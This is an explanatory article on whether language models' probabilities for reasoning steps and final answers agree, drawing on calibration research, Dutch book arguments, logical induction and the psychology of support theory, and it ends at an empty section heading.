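# Coherence between step-level and answer-level probabilities in language model reasoning

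## What step and answer probabilities are

A language model that works through a question in steps can assign a probability to each step and another to its final answer. Suppose it is asked who wrote a certain novel and in which country that author was born. The model names an author and assigns a probability of 0.9 that the name is correct. It then names a country and assigns a probability of 0.8 that this is the birthplace, assuming the author is correct. When asked about the final answer as a whole, it gives a probability of 0.95.

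The model inferred the country from the author, yet it gives the answer a higher probability than either of the steps that led to it. The answer can be somewhat more probable than both steps being correct, because a model with the wrong author may still land on the right country by luck. But this can happen only when the author is wrong, which has a probability of 0.1. Both steps are correct with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the answer's probability must be between 0.72 and 0.82, and 0.95 is above that range. Anyone who wants to rely on the answer has three inconsistent probabilities and no obvious way to tell which to act on.

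The 0.9 and the 0.8 are step-level probabilities, each the probability that one step is correct. They can come from the model itself or from a separate scorer, such as a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution. The 0.95 is an answer-level probability, the probability that the final answer is correct. The 0.8 is a conditional step probability, because it assumes that the first step was correct. The marginal step probability is the probability that the second step is correct whether or not the first step was, and it may well have a different value.

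### What counts as a step

A step is one intermediate claim or operation in a model's written reasoning. Having models write out their reasoning became common after Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few worked solutions before a question for the model to imitate, and called the result a chain of thought, "a series of intermediate reasoning steps". With eight worked examples, Google's PaLM model achieved the best score at the time on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Today's reasoning models write long chains without such examples, and researchers call the full text a trace.

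The steps in the novel question are easy to tell apart, but there is no generally accepted way to divide a trace that runs to many pages. *TRACES* (2026) reports no consensus on what a reasoning step is and lists four methods in use: dividing the trace at every token or sentence, at every paragraph, at special markers that the model has to write, or wherever a prompted model puts the boundary.

Most researchers split reasoning into steps at blank lines. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) supports this by citing PRM800K, a large set of solutions whose newline-separated steps were labelled by human annotators, which suggests that paragraph breaks often fall where a person would see a new subgoal. It concedes that direct validation remains limited. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes that splitting at blank lines can break up a piece of code, a derivation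 several lines long or a plain list of cases, so it splits only where a sentence has ended before the blank line. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) instead has a language model place the boundaries without rewriting any of the text. *StepWiser* (2025) provides rules that a model can follow when doing this. Each chunk should serve one purpose and follow one unbroken line of logic, and a new chunk should start when, for example, the work moves from solving for a variable to verifying the answer.

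Where the reasoning is cut into steps determines which claims get a probability. If one paragraph names both the author and the country and is treated as a single step, one number covers both claims, leaving no separate probabilities to compare. If a cut falls in the middle of an equation, the fragment is neither true nor false, so it is hard to say what a probability of its being correct would mean.

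### Three kinds of confidence

There are many methods for getting a probability from a model. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) alone compares 27. The methods fall into three families.

Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes out as a number when asked. A typical prompt, printed in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), contains the question, the model's own proposed answer and a request for a score from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). The method goes back to *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), in which Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to attach such numbers to its answers in arithmetic. Their training target for each answer was GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of problem. They recognised that this could teach the model to give low confidence to 10 × 10 = 100, because most two-digit multiplications were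 hard for it.

Token-based confidence is computed from the probabilities a model uses to generate text, and it measures how much more likely the model is to write one thing than another. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each point it has a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far. Some vendors let users see these probabilities, but only for the most likely tokens (the top 20, according to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025)). A popular variant, P(True), comes from Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The model first proposes an answer, then judges whether that answer is true or false, and the researcher uses the probability of the token "True" as the measure of confidence.

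Sampling agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, and it measures how stable the answer is. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026), for example, samples 16 answers from the model and uses a judging model to group those that mean the same. If 12 of the 16 name Ireland, then Ireland gets 0.75. Reading that 0.75 as a degree of belief assumes that the spread of the samples reflects the model's uncertainty about the world. This assumption can fail, because a model that makes the same mistake every time has perfect agreement.

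Token probabilities are the easiest of the three to misread. They measure how likely a model is to write a sentence, not how likely the sentence is to be true. "The author was born in Ireland", "the author comes from Ireland" and "Ireland is the author's native country" make much the same claim, and even a model certain of that claim must divide its probability among the wordings, so each may get very little. Lin and colleagues made this point in 2022. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) separated three kinds of uncertainty that a token probability combines: which claim to make next, how to word it, and what the fact is, of which only the last bears on truth. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compared kinds of token in five models and found higher average certainty on digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation than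 on ordinary words. A step full of algebra could therefore look more certain than a step of prose for reasons that have little to do with whether either is correct. P(True) avoids the problem of wording because the model chooses between two fixed labels, but it depends on how well the model judges its own answers.

The three kinds of confidence measure different things, and in practice they often disagree. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models from 2024. They elicited stated confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero. The formats barely agreed, with rank correlations from −0.07 to 0.25, where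 1 means the same ordering. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the model chose to pass in about 27% of those cases. At 90% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points, compared with zero for passing, so passing is inconsistent with the stated confidence.

Much the same happens with steps in newer and larger models. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored the steps of long traces by three methods. The first weights token probabilities using the model's internal activations and carries uncertainty forward from earlier steps. The second uses token probabilities alone. The third keeps the trace up to a given step, has the model continue from there ten times, and counts how many continuations agree with the original step. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert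 questions, QwQ-32B's average confidence was 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70 respectively, but only 11% of its final answers were correct. The gaps should be interpreted cautiously, because the second figure is a rescaled log-probability and was not meant as a probability of being correct. The third is closest to a conditional step probability, but it conditions on the earlier steps as written, whether or not they are correct.

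Researchers have not settled which kind of probability is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons reached conflicting conclusions, and that the best kind can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same. A step-level number of one kind and an answer-level number of another may therefore conflict simply because they measure different things.

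### Calibration and coherence

Such probabilities can be judged by their calibration or their coherence. They are calibrated if they match how often the claims are true, so 80% of the claims given a probability of 0.8 should be true. They are coherent if at least one probability distribution is consistent with all of them. Checking calibration requires many questions and an answer key, but checking coherence requires only several probabilities for claims whose logical relations are known.

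It is tempting to think that a well-calibrated model must be coherent, or that a coherent one must be roughly right. Neither is so.

Calibration is a surprisingly weak requirement. *On Individual Risk* (2014) describes a weather forecaster who ignores all evidence and says 50% every day in a place where it rains on half the days. The forecaster is calibrated overall, even if it rains exactly every other day. A model can do the same by always stating its average accuracy. Matta and colleagues show that its calibration error is then exactly zero, though the stated probability gives no information about any particular question. Suppose the average is 0.6 and the model gives that probability to any proposed answer. If it is asked about an author's birthplace, it gives 0.6 to Ireland and 0.6 to Canada. Only one can be correct, so the two probabilities should sum to at most 1, but they sum to 1.2.

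*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives an example of a predictor that is calibrated on every answer put to it but is still incoherent. The example avoids the objection that this model is calibrated only on the answers it would itself give. Suppose an event happens half the time. Asked whether it will happen, the predictor says 1 when it will and 0 when it won't. Asked whether it will fail to happen, the predictor always says 0.5. Both series of answers are perfectly calibrated, but the two probabilities add up to 1.5 when the event happens and 0.5 when it doesn't, instead of 1.

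Real models' stated confidence can behave much like the constant forecaster. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, Ghosh and colleagues found a smaller calibration error for stated confidence (0.037) than for sampling agreement (0.070), largely because stated confidence stayed near the average. But it had only half the resolution of sampling agreement, where resolution measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

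Conversely, coherent probabilities can be wrong. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a dogmatist who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. Similarly, a model that gives probability 1 to the wrong author, the wrong country and the wrong final answer is coherent, so checking its coherence will not reveal these errors.

Kato proves that calibrated answers must be coherent on average, even if they are incoherent on single occasions. (In the example above, both series average 0.5, so the averages add up to 1.) Incoherence that remains after averaging is therefore evidence of miscalibration, and it can be detected without an answer key. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports such incoherence in Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. When three separate yes/no questions covered all the possible outcomes,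 their probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, so the probabilities for at least one of the questions must be too high on average.

### The Dutch book argument

The classic argument that probabilities should be coherent is based on betting. It treats a probability as a price. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.6, then 60 cents is a fair price for buying or selling a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to "the author was born in Ireland" and 0.5 to "the author was not born in Ireland". A bettor using these probabilities would pay $1.10 for both tickets. Exactly one of them pays out, so the bettor gets $1 back and loses 10 cents wherever the author was born. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, made at someone's stated probabilities, that loses them money whatever happens.

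Andrews and Sarkar describe an actual model's forecast of a stock's return. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of up to one, and 0.8167 to a movement of up to one in either direction. The third event is the first two combined. If tickets that pay $1 are priced at these probabilities, a bettor can buy one on each of the first two events for $0.7833 in total and sell one on the third for $0.8167. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the bettor keeps about three cents.

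The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general result that someone's betting prices allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side, if and only if those prices break the rules of probability. The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti introduced the word "coherent" for beliefs that no Dutch book can exploit.

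This does not settle whether incoherence is irrational. A person with incoherent beliefs can refuse to bet or never meet a clever bookmaker, and reversing the bets can even guarantee them a gain. A language model asked about a novel isn't betting. Despite these objections, the argument can still be used to measure a model's incoherence. The largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, where distance is the largest change any single probability needs. Andrews and Sarkar use the argument this way, and stress that the measure describes a model's responses, which may or may not reflect anything we would call beliefs.

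### Why it matters in use

The main reason people want these probabilities is to decide when to trust an answer. When confidence is low, a system may decline to answer, hand the question to a stronger model, or send it to a person, and each of these needs a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, software that checks the final answer to the novel question accepts it at 0.95, while software that checks the steps stops at the country, which has a probability of 0.8. Kato describes a similar problem in customer service, where one rule sends a message to billing if it probably asks for a refund and another sends it to general support if it probably asks for something else. If the two probabilities add up to more than 1, both rules can apply to the same message.

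Step-level numbers can also help locate the mistake once an answer looks doubtful. *Reasoning Jury* numbers the steps of a trace so that a checking model can identify the defective one, such as step 14. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a display for human checkers that shades each word by its token-based uncertainty. Token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording, so the display will presumably shade some words that contain no mistake.

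The stakes are highest with agents, which are models that run commands, send messages or spend money while they work. An agent acts on its intermediate conclusions, so a probability for the final result may come too late to prevent harm. Stopping the agent in time requires a rule based on step-level probabilities, such as halting when the probability that every step so far is correct falls below a threshold. That probability is calculated by combining the steps' probabilities, so it is unreliable if they are inconsistent with each other. If the steps indicate a serious risk of error while the agent's overall confidence is still 0.95, whether it stops depends on which number the programmer chose.

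## Probabilities for steps of deduction

Whether a step of algebra is correct depends only on logic and the axioms of arithmetic, unlike a novelist's birthplace, which nobody could work out by thought alone. Standard probability theory leaves no room for doubt about such a step, because it requires every logical truth to have probability 1, along with everything that follows from axioms that have probability 1. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, because only a reasoner who knew all the consequences of the axioms could meet the requirement.

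Suppose a model solves the equation 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. It first expands the bracket to get 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, and gives this step a probability of 0.9. It then concludes that x = 17, with a probability of 0.95 assuming that the expansion is correct. When asked about the answer as a whole, it gives 0.97. Both steps are correct (with x = 17, each side of the equation is 39), so all three probabilities must be 1 to be coherent. The 0.9 is incoherent on its own, because if the model sells a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if the expansion is correct, a bettor who checks the algebra is sure of a 10-cent profit.

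*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) gives an example from mathematics. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, since a mathematical truth follows from anything. A claim can't be less probable than another claim that implies it, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory wasn't designed for the uncertainty of someone who hasn't computed the digit. They can resolve it by thinking more, without the new observation that a hidden coin toss would require.

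For a mathematical solution, strict coherence therefore amounts to knowing which steps are correct. Checking for it would be no easier than grading the solution, although coherence checks were attractive because they need no answer key.

### Doubt about correct calculations

It still seems reasonable to be less than certain of a correct calculation. David Hume made the classic case for this in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He argued that the rules of mathematics are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them. Anyone who finishes a calculation should therefore consult "a kind of history of all the instances" in which their reasoning went right or wrong, and set their confidence by that record and the difficulty of the question. Hume observed that mathematicians already trust a new proof more each time they go over it, and more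 again when their friends approve it. Merchants similarly arrange long accounts in a way that gives security beyond the accountant's skill (presumably by double-entry book-keeping).

Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, puts a price on this kind of doubt. If someone has to solve a quadratic equation, will lose $1,000 if they get it wrong, and has solved 95% of such equations correctly in the past, insurance against a mistake is worth $50 to them, even though their solution is already either right or wrong.

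Hume also argued that doubt about a long sum must extend to its parts. Any long addition breaks down into additions of two numbers, and if all of these were certain, the total would be certain too. This agrees with a modern result, Adams's theorem, by which the uncertainty of a conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises it follows from. If a total reached through 100 small additions has a 5% chance of being wrong, the additions must have at least a 0.05% chance of error on average. Hume also argued that no single addition is certain, because if one were, all would be. This is less convincing, since a person can be certain of 2 + 2 and unsure of 4,879 + 7,346.

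Hume then applied the same argument to the 95%. That estimate is also a judgement and may be mistaken, so we should rationally doubt it. The estimate of that doubt may be mistaken as well, and so on without end. He thought that each new doubt reduces our confidence a little until none is left. (Millican notes that zero on this scale means having no opinion, not being certain that the calculation is wrong.) Hume didn't believe that anyone actually loses all confidence, because nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe, but he could find no error in the reasoning.

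The standard reply, which goes back to the philosopher Thomas Reid, is that checking an estimate and finding it sound should strengthen confidence, not weaken it. Arithmetic supports this. Suppose someone puts their reliability at 95%, with a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is 85%. Their confidence in the solution should be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.94. If the alternative is 99% instead, it should be 0.954, which is above the original 95%. Further doubts only change the weights in this average, so confidence stays between the lowest and highest reliability the person considers possible and doesn't shrink to zero.

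Millican suggests that Hume may have been thinking of something like a bet that pays only if four horses all win, where each extra race reduces the chance of winning the bet. The steps of a calculation are like those races, so a longer calculation usually deserves less confidence. But a doubt about a doubt isn't another step in the calculation. Millican objects that no one is rationally required to begin the regress. Someone who finds that their past estimates of their accuracy ran three points too high should lower 95% to 92%. But hardly anyone has such a record, let alone a record of how well they judge their own estimates, and without new information another level of doubt gives no basis for changing the estimate.

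### The preface paradox

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a writer who believes every statement in their new book. Readers found mistakes in the writer's earlier books, so the writer also believes, and admits in the preface, that at least one statement in this one is false. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, but they can't all be true.

The conflict doesn't arise for degrees of belief. Suppose the book makes 300 statements, each with a probability of 0.99. If the errors are independent, the probability that all the statements are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so the author should be about 95% sure that the book contains a mistake. Without independence, the probability that they are all true can coherently be anything from 0 to 0.99. But if each statement has a probability of 0.999, the probability of at least one mistake is at most 300 × 0.001 = 0.3, so the author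 can't coherently think that the book probably contains one.

The problem arises when belief is all-or-nothing, because believing two things then normally commits a person to believing both together. Makinson's tentative answer was that each belief is rational but the set of them isn't, so the author has to change some of them. Makinson called this implication "perhaps unwelcome". *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) instead attributes the problem to the rule for joining separate conclusions into one, which is unreliable under uncertainty, and accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational.

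Software that accepts or rejects steps based on their probabilities has the same problem. A checker that accepts any step with a probability of at least 0.95 may accept all 20 steps of a solution. If each step has a probability of exactly 0.95 and errors are independent, the probability that all 20 are correct is only 0.36.

Degrees of belief easily resolve the preface paradox for a work of history. But the real preface that Makinson quotes comes from a textbook on the foundations of mathematics. A strictly coherent author would give probability 1 to every correct theorem and 0 to every false one, and so would know whether the book contained a mistake. Degrees of belief can resolve the paradox for mathematics only if a correct theorem can have a probability below 1. Two ways to allow this are to relax the coherence requirements for limited reasoners and to change what the probability refers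 to.

### Weaker rules for limited reasoners

In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking made the rules of probability depend on what a person knows. A person has to give a logical truth probability 1 only once they know it is a logical truth. If one claim implies another, they have to treat the second as at least as probable as the first only once they know about the implication. The Dutch book argument supports no more than this, because people can't be expected to foresee a loss that follows only from mathematics they haven't worked out.

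By this standard, the model may give 0.9 to its expansion of the bracket, but its probabilities must still be consistent with the connection between its steps and its answer if it knows that connection. If the expansion is correct, the answer is correct exactly when the second step is. The chain rule gives the probability that both steps are correct by multiplying the first step's probability by the second's given the first. Here that is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the answer must have at least that probability. It can have at most 0.1 more, for the case where the expansion is wrong and the model reaches 17 by luck. The 0.97 exceeds this limit of 0.955, so the three probabilities are incoherent even under Hacking's weaker rule.

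A model that has substituted 17 back into the equation has good reason to be confident in the answer, so it should keep the 0.97 and raise the probabilities of the steps. If it leaves the first at 0.9, it has to raise the second to at least 0.967.

Hacking's rule offers little guidance on what to believe before one knows. It allows a model that hasn't checked the expansion to assign it a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9. Garrabrant and colleagues make this complaint about such proposals in general. It is also hard to say what a language model knows, since it may apply a rule in one problem and overlook it in the next.

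Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard that also covers the period before a proof. As in the Dutch book argument, probabilities serve as prices. Every day the reasoner posts a price for a $1 ticket on each mathematical sentence, while a slow process proves theorems in the background. Traders buy and sell at these prices, using any strategy a computer can work out in a reasonable time. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. For example, if a reasoner priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader who bought one ticket a day would gain 50 cents every day once the proof had appeared. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it.

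The standard is weaker than the ban on Dutch books because it tolerates limited losses, as well as losses that only a trader with unlimited computing power could inflict. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet it. The algorithm combines all possible traders into one fund, gives each a budget, and chooses prices each day at which the fund can make almost nothing.

*Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor's probabilities converge to coherent values, with theorems at 1 and contradictions at 0. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that even sentences that can't be proved or refuted get sensible probabilities, and that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

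An inductor also learns patterns before it can prove the individual cases. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. The inductor learns to give the three outputs probabilities that add up to about 1, long before it could find the correct one by running the program. Similarly, given an endless series of equations with worked solutions, it would learn to keep each answer's probability within the range that the steps allow.

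But these results guarantee nothing about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would still be one if all its probabilities on the 23rd day were set to zero. On day 17, an inductor might give 0.12 to the claim that two sentences are both true and 0.01 to one of those sentences. No computable formula can give the time an inductor will take to become confident of a given theorem, since such a formula would make it possible to decide whether any given sentence is provable, and no algorithm can do that. Garrabrant and colleagues call their own algorithm "ultimately impractical".

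Under this standard, an error counts against a reasoner only if it persists and a trader could easily exploit it, so a single set of numbers such as 0.9, 0.95 and 0.97 neither meets nor breaks the standard. Incoherence that remains on average over many questions, like that of the commercial model Jev, comes closer to being such an error than any single inconsistency does.

### Step probabilities as error frequencies

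Hume's appeal to past errors suggests a simpler solution, which is to treat 0.9 as the frequency with which this model expands such brackets correctly, rather than the probability that 3(x − 4) equals 3x − 12. A frequency below 1 doesn't conflict with any law of logic. Lin and colleagues' training targets for GPT-3 were frequencies of this kind. Such a frequency depends on which problems are grouped together, as their worry about 10 × 10 showed. For the bracket, the group might contain all brackets, brackets with a minus sign, or only brackets with small numbers.

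Logical inductors also rely on frequencies when they find no better way to predict. They learn to give about 10% to the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7. But Garrabrant and colleagues show that a record of past accuracy can mislead when errors are linked. They imagine a list of sentences in which the first depends on whether one distant digit of π is even, the next ten all depend on whether another digit is even, the next hundred on a third, and so on. A probability of 50% is right for each sentence, yet just after a large group turns out true, nearly all the sentences given 50% so far will have been true. A model that has learned a rule of algebra incorrectly will likewise make the same mistake wherever it uses the rule, so its record on a thousand such steps may be weak evidence of its accuracy on others.

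The frequency reading also gives up the standard probability rule that equivalent claims have equal probabilities. Expanding 3(x − 4) into 3x − 12 and factorising 3x − 12 into 3(x − 4) depend on the same identity, but a model may be better at expanding than at factorising. Hacking's rule would require equal probabilities for both forms of the identity once the model knew they were equivalent.

The limits on the answer's probability still hold if all three numbers describe the same set of solutions. Suppose the model expands the bracket correctly in 900 of 1,000 solutions and gets the second step right in 855 of those. The answer is correct in those 855 cases and in at most 100 others, so it can't be correct 970 times.

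This limit does not apply if the numbers come from different sets. The model might correctly expand 90% of all brackets, including long and difficult ones, but 99% of the brackets in simple equations like this one. It could then solve 97% of the simple equations. Both 0.9 and 0.97 would be accurate frequencies, and they would appear to conflict only because 0.9 is the rate for all brackets while 0.97 is the rate for simple equations.

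## Support theory: how description changes judged probability

The wording of questions can also make two probabilities conflict. In one experiment, people put the chance of dying from a natural cause in the United States at 58% on average. Other participants judged the natural causes one at a time and gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to "other natural causes". These three categories cover every natural death without overlapping, so their probabilities should also add up to 58%, but they added up to 73%.

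To explain such results, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. Unpacking means replacing a description with a list of the ways the event can happen. Subadditivity occurs when people give an event a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give its mutually exclusive parts.

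### From support to probability

Support is a number for the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. It may come from data, such as a homicide rate, or from an impression, such as how closely a student fits the stereotype of an engineer. When exactly one of two hypotheses A and B is true, the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

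Here A is the focal hypothesis, meaning the one the question is about, and s(A) and s(B) are the supports of the two descriptions.

*The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) uses the example of a student who must be majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Suppose the evidence gives each major a support of 6. Someone who weighed economics against the other three one by one would give it a probability of 6 / (6 + 18) = 0.25. But someone asked "Is it economics?" weighs economics against "not economics", which doesn't name the other majors. If that vaguer description evokes a support of only 12, economics gets 6 / (6 + 12) = 0.33. The same happens for each of the other majors, so the four probabilities add up to 1.33.

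"Not economics" is an implicit disjunction, because it covers several possibilities without naming them. "Political science, psychology or sociology" is an explicit disjunction that describes the same event. In the 1994 version of the theory, the support of an explicit disjunction was simply the sum of the supports of its parts. Rottenstreich and Tversky revised this in 1997 to allow a lower value. For a homicide (H), which either an acquaintance (Ha) or a stranger (Hs) committed, the revised rule is:

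s(H) ≤ s(Ha or Hs) ≤ s(Ha) + s(Hs)

The first inequality implies that mentioning both kinds of killer in a question should raise the judged probability of homicide, or at least not lower it. A list may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make familiar ones more prominent. The second inequality implies that the two kinds have at least as much combined support when people consider them separately as when one question names both.

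### Two predictions

The formula implies that the probabilities of a hypothesis and its complement add up to 1. In the example, economics gets 6/18 and "not economics" gets 12/18. The 12 may be far too low, but the fractions would add up to 1 whatever its value, because their denominator is the sum of their numerators.

With more than two possibilities, the judged probabilities should add up to 1 or more. Suppose that exactly one of the hypotheses A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ is true. The support of "not A₁" is at most the sum of the other hypotheses' supports, so the judged probability of A₁ is at least s(A₁) divided by the sum of all n supports. Likewise, the judged probability of every other hypothesis is at least its own support divided by the same sum. These minimums add up to 1, so the total is at least 1.

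The gap between a whole and its parts therefore has two possible sources. "Natural causes" may evoke less support than cancer, heart attack and the other causes do when listed separately, which lowers the 58%. When the question is about cancer alone, "not cancer" doesn't name the other causes of death, which raises the 18%. The theory doesn't determine whether the 58% or the 73% is closer to the truth.

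### Students, physicians and traders

Koehler and colleagues asked 115 Stanford students and staff how likely a student was to have each of four majors, given one course the student had taken. The instructions explained that giving 35% to one major meant giving 65% to the others. To avoid prompting people to make the four numbers add up to 100%, the experimenters didn't group the questions by course, and they changed the student's name from one major to the next. Only 7 participants had totals of 100% or less.

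The totals were higher for courses that fitted all the majors well. Another group of 46 students rated how closely each course was related to the social sciences as a whole, from 0 to 10. Statistics (rated 7.31) and Western civilisation (6.91) produced higher totals than French literature (3.36) and modern physics (2.44). Under ordinary probability theory, a course that fits all four majors equally well is no evidence for any one of them, so it shouldn't raise all four probabilities.

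Koehler and colleagues suggest that people examine the alternatives less thoroughly when the focal hypothesis already looks strong. They write this as w = 1 − b × s(A), where s(A) is the focal hypothesis's support and w is the fraction of the alternatives' support that remains when the question doesn't name them. If b is 0.05 and each major has a support of 4, then w is 0.8, each major's judged probability is 4 / (4 + 0.8 × 12) = 0.29, and the four probabilities total about 1.18. If each major has a support of 10, w falls to 0.5, each probability is 10 / (10 + 0.5 × 30) = 0.4, and the total is 1.6.

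The formula is nearly untestable by itself, because one can choose support values to fit any two complementary judgements that add up to 1. The separate relatedness ratings give an independent measure of support, although Koehler and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes people base their probability judgements on the quality being rated.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found subadditivity among physicians. They described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior doctors at Stanford. Half divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list, but the same possibilities got a total of 69% when the long list split them into four items. Gastroenteritis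 got 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

A simpler explanation for some of this may be that the doctors started by dividing 100% equally among the items and adjusted too little. Equal shares would be 33% on the short list and 17% on the long one, close to what they gave gastroenteritis. But equal shares can't explain why they gave "none of the above" as much as 50% on the short list.

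Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician judged the probability of only one outcome, so nobody had to divide 100% among the outcomes. The average judgements were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. These add up to 164% (95% confidence interval 134% to 194%). All four averages were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, so in this case the judgements of the parts were too high.

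Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay (78% on average) and half judged the chance that he would die (21%). The total was 99%, with an interval from 94% to 104%. This counts against the idea that people simply overestimate whatever a question is about, because the total should then exceed 100%. The result isn't perfectly comparable with the one for four outcomes, because experts rather than students made those judgments.

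Another objection is that asking about an outcome hints that it is reasonably likely. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that such hints may contribute, but the Tel Aviv physicians knew that their colleagues were judging other outcomes, which should have weakened any hint.

The wording also affected decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with lupus who had a fever and a headache. One version said many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis", and 20% of students recommended a CT scan of her head. The other version also named four disorders inside the skull, and 32% recommended the scan. Some students may have taken the longer list as advice from whoever wrote the case, so this result is weaker evidence for the theory than the heart-attack totals.

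Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, studied how professional options traders price gambles. When the chances were known, the traders' prices matched the expected values. When the payoff depended on future stock values, the traders had to judge the chances themselves, and their prices violated expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An event affected the price more when it made an impossible payoff possible, or a possible payoff certain, than when it only changed how likely the payoff was. Fox and colleagues attribute this to subadditive probability judgements. The traders could evidently work out an expected value, so the problem probably lay in how they judged the chances.

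### Lists that lower the judgement

Unpacking doesn't always raise the judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, varied whether the listed examples were typical of their category. Typical examples had no effect, and atypical ones lowered the judged probability. Someone who reads "death from disease" probably thinks of cancer and heart disease already, so naming them adds little. "Death from cirrhosis or any other disease" may draw attention from these common causes to a much rarer one.

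To explain their findings, Sloman and colleagues propose that people interpret a category narrowly, in terms of its typical members, so examples in the question can replace the ones people would have thought of themselves. This contradicts the inequality s(H) ≤ s(Ha or Hs), and they conclude that support theory as formulated can't account for the results. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski also compared lists of representative and unrepresentative examples, and they didn't find the effect that support theory predicts either.

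In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) report six studies in which listing an event's details often made it seem less likely, especially when those details were already easy to think of. They suggest that extra detail makes a description harder to process, and that people take this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. On this view, a list can still raise the judged probability by reminding people of things they had overlooked, so its net effect depends on which influence is stronger. A defender of support theory could accept this only by giving up the claim that unpacking never lowers a judgement.

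*Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2018) models probability judgments with the mathematics of quantum theory, without assuming quantum processes in the brain. In ordinary probability theory, "A" and "A with B, or A without B" are the same set of possibilities and must have the same probability. In the quantum model, two questions need not refer to subsets of one common set, so the two descriptions can have different probabilities. The paper treats both increases and decreases in judged probability from unpacking as facts to explain. A model flexible enough to fit both is hard to refute unless something else determines in advance which one to expect.

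These exceptions concern lists within a single question. They don't directly challenge the results for causes of death, majors and heart attacks, where people judged the parts separately and the experimenters added up the answers. But Busemeyer and colleagues point out that adding judgements requires stronger assumptions about measurement than comparing them. Comparing two answers assumes only that people give higher numbers to events they consider more likely, while adding them treats the numbers as accurate reports of probability. If someone never gives an answer below 5%, their answers for 30 mutually exclusive possibilities will total at least 150%, however well they weigh the evidence. Random error in judgements can also inflate such totals.

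### Complements that don't add up to 1

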